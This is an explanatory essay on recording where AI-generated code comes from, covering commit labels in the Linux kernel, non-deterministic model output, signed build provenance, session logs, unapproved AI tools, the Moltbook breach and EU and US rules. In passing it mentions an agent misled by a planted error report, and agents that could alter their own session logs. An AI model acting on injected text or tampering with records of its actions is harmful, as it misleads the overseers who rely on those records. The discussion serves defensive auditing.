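Suppose the shop learns, a year after release, that its order lookup shows customers each other's orders. Fixing the mistake takes a few minutes, but the security team also has to find out whether other programs contain it, whether somebody planted it, and who should have caught it. To do that, the team needs the code's provenance, including any later changes. When people wrote the code, the team could often fill gaps in the record by asking them. If an agent wrote it, the session ended long ago, and the developer who started the session may remember little of what the agent did.

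### What has to be tracked

Models produce more than code for a company. In *From Code-Centric to Intent-Centric Software Engineering*, De La Cruz (2026) counts prompts, model weights and retrieval pipelines among the parts of modern software. Companies already keep three kinds of record that might cover these. Version control stores every saved version of a file, an inventory lists systems and components with their owners, and an audit log shows who did what and when. The table shows what each normally contains, though practice varies.

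| Generated artifact | Version control | Inventory | Audit log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application code | Yes | Usually only the packages it uses | Merges and releases, but not the session that wrote it |
| Infrastructure settings, such as network rules | Yes, if the team keeps them as files | The cloud provider lists the resulting servers | Yes, under whichever credential made the change |
| Database queries | Only those inside a program | No | Only if the database logs queries |
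| Tests | Yes | No | Results, often for a limited time |
| Prompts | Sometimes for system prompts, rarely for others | Rarely | Perhaps in the tool's own history |
| Agent instruction files | Yes for a project's file, no for a developer's private one | Rarely | Edits, but seldom which sessions loaded the file |
| Small applications built by staff outside engineering | Rarely | Rarely | Perhaps at the outside company that hosts them |

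The gaps matter most where an artifact can do harm without passing through a repository. A query that the support desk's model writes during a conversation exists for a fraction of a second, so if the database doesn't log it, nobody can later find out what the query was. An application in the last row may run for years. A marketing employee can describe a complaints tracker to a web service that writes and hosts the program, then upload a list of customers, without anyone in engineering knowing.

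### Commit labels and mixed authorship

The simplest way to record a model's involvement is a label in each commit message. Earlier in 2026, the developers of the Linux kernel introduced an "Assisted-by" label for the name of the AI tool and the model version.

Compliance was low. Corbet (2026), replying on the kernel's mailing list in July, counted 706 labelled commits in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that the share had reached about 10% of 18,533 commits by October, and that kernel developers believed actual use was much wider. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others deliberately left the label out. At least one maintainer removed the labels before accepting changes, according to a note accompanying a July patch.

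Labels are incomplete elsewhere too. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories. Of the 13,617 that mentioned an AI tool, 4,215 (31%) clearly credited it with help. This figure doesn't show how often developers disclose AI use, because nearly every commit in the sample mentioned AI and the study couldn't count developers who used a model without saying so. The best predictor of a clear credit was which tool the developer used, perhaps because some tools add one automatically.

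*Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) looked at 23,065 commits in 203 student repositories from three years of a prototyping course. Some students named an AI tool in their project descriptions, but no commit carried the co-author line that coding agents can add. The older cohorts had fewer such agents available, which makes the absence less surprising.

Missing records of AI use also limit what anyone can learn about AI-written code in general. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) found 6,699 repositories with AI-written commits by searching for traces that 29 tools leave in account names, email addresses and co-author lines. A developer who copies a function from a chat window leaves no such trace, so the function counts as human work.

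Even an honest contributor may not know when a label applies. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026), one developer listed different degrees of help. A model might write a whole patch from one request, write a patch that a person then checks line by line, explore designs before the person writes the code, or only help find the bug. Some projects have tried to grade the amount of help. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) describes one, picoclaw, that makes contributors choose between "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" and "mostly human-written". These grades give a reviewer more information than a single label, but each one covers the whole change. If an agent wrote the shop's order lookup and a developer rewrote half of it, "mostly AI-generated" doesn't show which of them removed the permission check.

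Nobody can reliably enforce such a rule on outsiders. A contributor to the thread *coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026) pointed out that a person who denies using a model can't be proved wrong, so the rule penalises those who admit it. Another replied that kernel work depends on trust, and that maintainers will demand more from anyone they catch deceiving them.

A company is in a better position because it chooses its developers' tools and can configure the coding agent to add the label. Developers then don't have to remember to add it or overcome any embarrassment about doing so. Code that developers paste in from elsewhere will still be unlabeled, and some teams lose labels when they combine several commits into one.

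### The same prompt can give different code

With some care, a team can make a compiler produce exactly the same file from the same source code every time. An auditor can then rebuild the program from its source and compare hashes. Running a prompt again may not produce the same code, so an auditor may not be able to check generated code against its prompt in this way.

Models usually choose each token partly at random. Developers can turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely token, but its answers can still vary. In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to an open-weight model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York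 City".

The server had processed each request in a batch with others, and the batch size affected the order in which the hardware added numbers. Computers round after each addition, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally likely tokens. When He's team rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

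That fix helps only those who run the model themselves. A coding agent's work also depends on the files it read, the output of the tests and the packages available that day. A year later, the supplier may have retired the model.

The practical answer is to keep the generated code itself and build a reliable record from that point on. Signed build provenance is one such record. For the refund report, it might work like this:

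1. A reviewer accepts a particular commit.
2. The build pipeline fetches that commit into a fresh environment and builds the program.
3. The pipeline calculates the program's hash and writes a statement that links it to the commit, the build instructions and the time.
4. The pipeline signs the statement with a key that neither developers nor agents can use.
5. The shop's server refuses to run any program without a valid statement.

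If somebody swaps the program after step 3, its hash no longer matches. If the report later proves faulty, the team can identify the exact commit that went into it. SLSA, a public framework for software supply chains, defines levels of this protection based on how well the pipeline guards the key.

The statement doesn't cover anything that happened before the commit. It would be equally valid whether the code was written by a developer, an agent, or an agent misled by a planted error report. Extending signatures back to the agent is difficult when the code passes from one person to another along the way. In April, Blake (2026) withdrew a proposal for a signed label that would record an agent's actions on a kernel patch. The signature covered the exact state of the project's files. Kernel developers send patches by email, and maintainers apply them to a newer version of the code, so most of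 the signatures would have become invalid.

A log of the agent's session can fill part of this gap. It records the prompts, the files the agent read, its tool calls and the approvals it received. The shop could use it to check whether the request for the order lookup mentioned that orders were private, or whether the agent had read a stranger's text shortly before it left out the check. *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Software Security* (Giannakidis, 2026) recommends tagging every AI-generated commit with its prompt and model. Under the kernel's guidelines, contributors should include the prompts if there were only a few and a summary otherwise, which is more realistic for long sessions.

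Session logs contain whatever the agent read, which may include passwords and customer records, so the company has another store of secrets to protect. They grow quickly, and somebody has to decide how long to keep them. If the agent can write to the folder that holds a log, the log is weak evidence of what the agent did, so separate software should collect it. Logs are also more reliable about what the agent did than about why, because a model's explanation of its own choice may be wrong.

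### Tools that nobody approved

These records exist only for tools the company knows about. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Melbourne, working with the consultancy KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Nearly half of the employees who used AI at work admitted to breaking their employer's rules on it, and more than half had hidden their use or presented a model's work as their own. People may under-report such behaviour, so the true figures could be higher. The survey covered all kinds of work, not just software.

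Security teams usually respond by keeping an inventory. Many companies already have a software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a product. An AI bill of materials adds the models, datasets, plugins and agent frameworks. Giannakidis would also record each model's version and link every item to a human or agent owner. Nair, of the security company Snyk, suggests starting by scanning a company's code and servers for references to language models. Both wrote opinion pieces, and Snyk sells tools for this work, but an inventory is sensible because a company can't remove a malicious plugin without knowing which agents have it.

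A scan only finds what is on the systems it searches. It would find the support desk's model, but not the marketing employee's complaints tracker, which runs on another company's servers and may have been paid for on a personal card. Expense claims and records of which sites staff log in to are more likely to reveal the tracker. An inventory also lists a hosted model by name, and the supplier can change the model behind that name.

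Giving agents their own identities can expose unapproved tools as well as record approved ones. An agent with its own account is easy to identify in the order database's log, and the company can withdraw its access without locking out a person. But the log is reliable only if employees don't share their own access. An unapproved assistant running in an employee's browser under the employee's login looks like the employee in every log. The database could limit how many records one person may export, which would restrict both the employee and the assistant.

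Bans can also lead staff to hide the tools more carefully. Companies may do better to offer staff an approved place to build small applications, with a company login and no public access by default. The marketing employee then gets the tracker, and the security team learns that it exists. Somebody still has to decide which customer data the tracker may contain.

### Owners who cannot explain the code

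A company can record an owner for every artifact and still have nobody who understands the artifacts. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, is a well-documented example. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, announced that he had written none of its code and that AI had turned his design into a working site.

Within days, researchers at the security company Wiz found that outsiders could read and change the site's whole database. The code of Moltbook's web pages contained a key for its hosted database service. This is normal when rules in the database limit which rows each visitor may see, but Moltbook's database had no such rules. The exposed data included private messages, about 1.5 million agents' login tokens and 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook's team fixed the problem within hours of hearing about it.

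This failure resembles the one in the order lookup, since everything worked for honest visitors. Nobody had asked who was allowed to read each table, or tested the answer with an outsider's account. Better records of authorship would have made no difference, because everybody knew that a model had written the code and who owned the site.

Large open-source projects make one person answerable for each change. The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* prohibits agents from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that every change needs. Only a human can add it, and that person must review all the generated code and take full responsibility for it. By signing, contributors formally certify that they have the right to submit the code under the kernel's licence, which they could do honestly without understanding the code. A companion document, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*,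 therefore requires contributors to understand and be able to defend everything they submit. Maintainers may ask for an explanation and reject a contribution without detailed review if the contributor can't give one.

Maintainers used to judge from the quality of a contribution whether its author understood it. *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (Nelson, 2026) explains that, for the programming language Rust, a polished contribution is no longer a sign that its author made an effort or knows what it does. In August, five of Rust's teams adopted a policy on model use for the project's main repository.

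Asking for an explanation is a better test, but contributors can get one from a model and submit it. A company can also ask for a demonstration, which is harder to get from a model. Before releasing the order lookup, its owner could show a colleague what happens when Alice requests Bob's order, then turn the feature off and on again. This takes perhaps ten minutes, which is reasonable for customer data but excessive for a new heading on the refund report. Ownership should also belong to a team, since the person who signed may leave before anyone finds the flaw.

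### What current rules require

Two of the main documents on secure AI development are voluntary, and the binding law makes no exception for code that a model wrote.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Main relevance to generated artifacts |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law; reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Makers must report exploited flaws, whoever or whatever wrote the code |
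| NIST SP 800-218A | Voluntary US guidance from July 2024 | Track where models and their components came from; evaluate all source code before use |
| ETSI TS 104 223 | Voluntary specification from April 2025; a European Standard based on it, EN 304 223, followed in early 2026 | Keep an inventory of AI assets and a log of changes to system prompts |
| Linux kernel policy | Condition for contributing; no longer includes the "Assisted-by" label | A human signs, reviews and answers for each change |

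According to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, the Act covers hardware and software that companies make available on the EU market and that connects to another device or a network. It probably doesn't cover a support desk that the shop uses only on its own servers. If the shop publishes a phone app that shows customers their orders, the Act probably covers the app and the server function it can't work without.

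According to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, makers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe incidents. They must send a first warning within 24 hours of becoming aware and a fuller notification within 72. The duty also applies to products already on the market, including those the maker no longer supports. But the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that the duty depends on what the maker knows, so a company doesn't have to search all its old products for flaws.

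From December 2027, makers will also have to assess risks, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period, and keep a bill of materials that covers at least the packages a product directly depends on. The Act doesn't require them to record which functions a model wrote. Provenance is useful to them mainly because a company with 24 hours to report a flaw needs to know quickly which of its releases contain it. The European Commission published more than 80 pages of guidance on 27 July 2026. It isn't binding, but Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to follow it (*EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

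The NIST and ETSI documents deal mostly with products that contain a model. NIST, the US standards agency, wrote SP 800-218A to supplement its general guidance on secure software. The supplement is for companies that develop models, build them into products or buy them. ETSI, a European standards body, sets out 13 principles that cover a model's life from design to disposal. Both documents would apply to version B of the support desk. The weekly refund script is an ordinary program once an agent has written it, so ETSI's principles add little, and NIST's general guidance applies as it does to any script.

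### Should it matter where code came from?

NIST's document does not distinguish between human-written and AI-generated source code, because it assumes that teams should check all code before use. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, took a similar position in October. Linuxiac reports that he argued developers should understand what they submit, whichever tools they use, and sarcastically suggested that the kernel might as well forbid compilers.

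The comparison with compilers is only partly accurate. A developer who uses a compiler still reads and maintains the source code, which the compiler translates by fixed rules. A model's output is source code that somebody has to read, and the prompt can't replace it. But Torvalds is right that banning certain tools would be a poor substitute for competence. A careless person can write the unsafe order lookup without a model, and the test with Bob's order catches it either way.

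The argument for keeping the label is that reviewers have limited time and need to know where to spend it. In a July exchange quoted by Koolstra (2026), Jeff Layton proposed dropping the label because contributors followed the rule unevenly and its purpose was unclear. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, objected that he wanted to know whether a model was involved, though not which one, so that he could review the patch accordingly. The same week, Brauner (2026) offered a compromise that would have shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM" to avoid giving AI companies what he considered free advertising.

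A label that most people omit is a poor guide to where the risk is. Suppose models helped with 40% of kernel commits, but only 10% of all commits carried an accurate label. A third of the unlabelled commits would then also involve a model, and a reviewer who looked harder only at labelled changes would miss three-quarters of the model-assisted ones. By October, Kroah-Hartman supported removing the labelling requirement.

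There is also little evidence that a model's involvement is the right thing to look for, because no study has fairly compared current agents with professional developers. It is better to look at what the code can do, regardless of who or what wrote it.

Knowing where code came from is more useful once a fault has been found. Corbet recalled two reasons for recording the exact model: a court might rule against its maker over copyright, or the model might turn out to produce a certain kind of security flaw more often. He wouldn't guess whether either reason would ever matter in practice. The second is at least plausible, because models can differ in the mistakes they make, as with Kimi-K3's unsafe function for reading uploaded files. A team could find that mistake without labels by searching for the function's name. But it can't search for a missing permission check that way, so a list of everything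 the same model wrote would considerably reduce the code it had to review.

The kernel's developers settled on an arrangement that helps reviewers more than later investigators. According to the LWN report quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), maintainers still want to know how a patch came about, but contributors should explain it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches, rather than in the permanent record of changes. LPAR complains that nobody will then be able to tell easily whether a model introduced a defect. That is fair, although a determined investigator could still find the letters in the mailing list's public archive.

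The shop's coding agents can label their own commits with almost no effort, so the shop doesn't have to persuade thousands of outsiders to be honest, as the kernel project does. Its pipeline can apply the same tests to every change, whatever the label. If the order lookup leaks a customer's address, the team can immediately check the other functions that the agent wrote in the same session.
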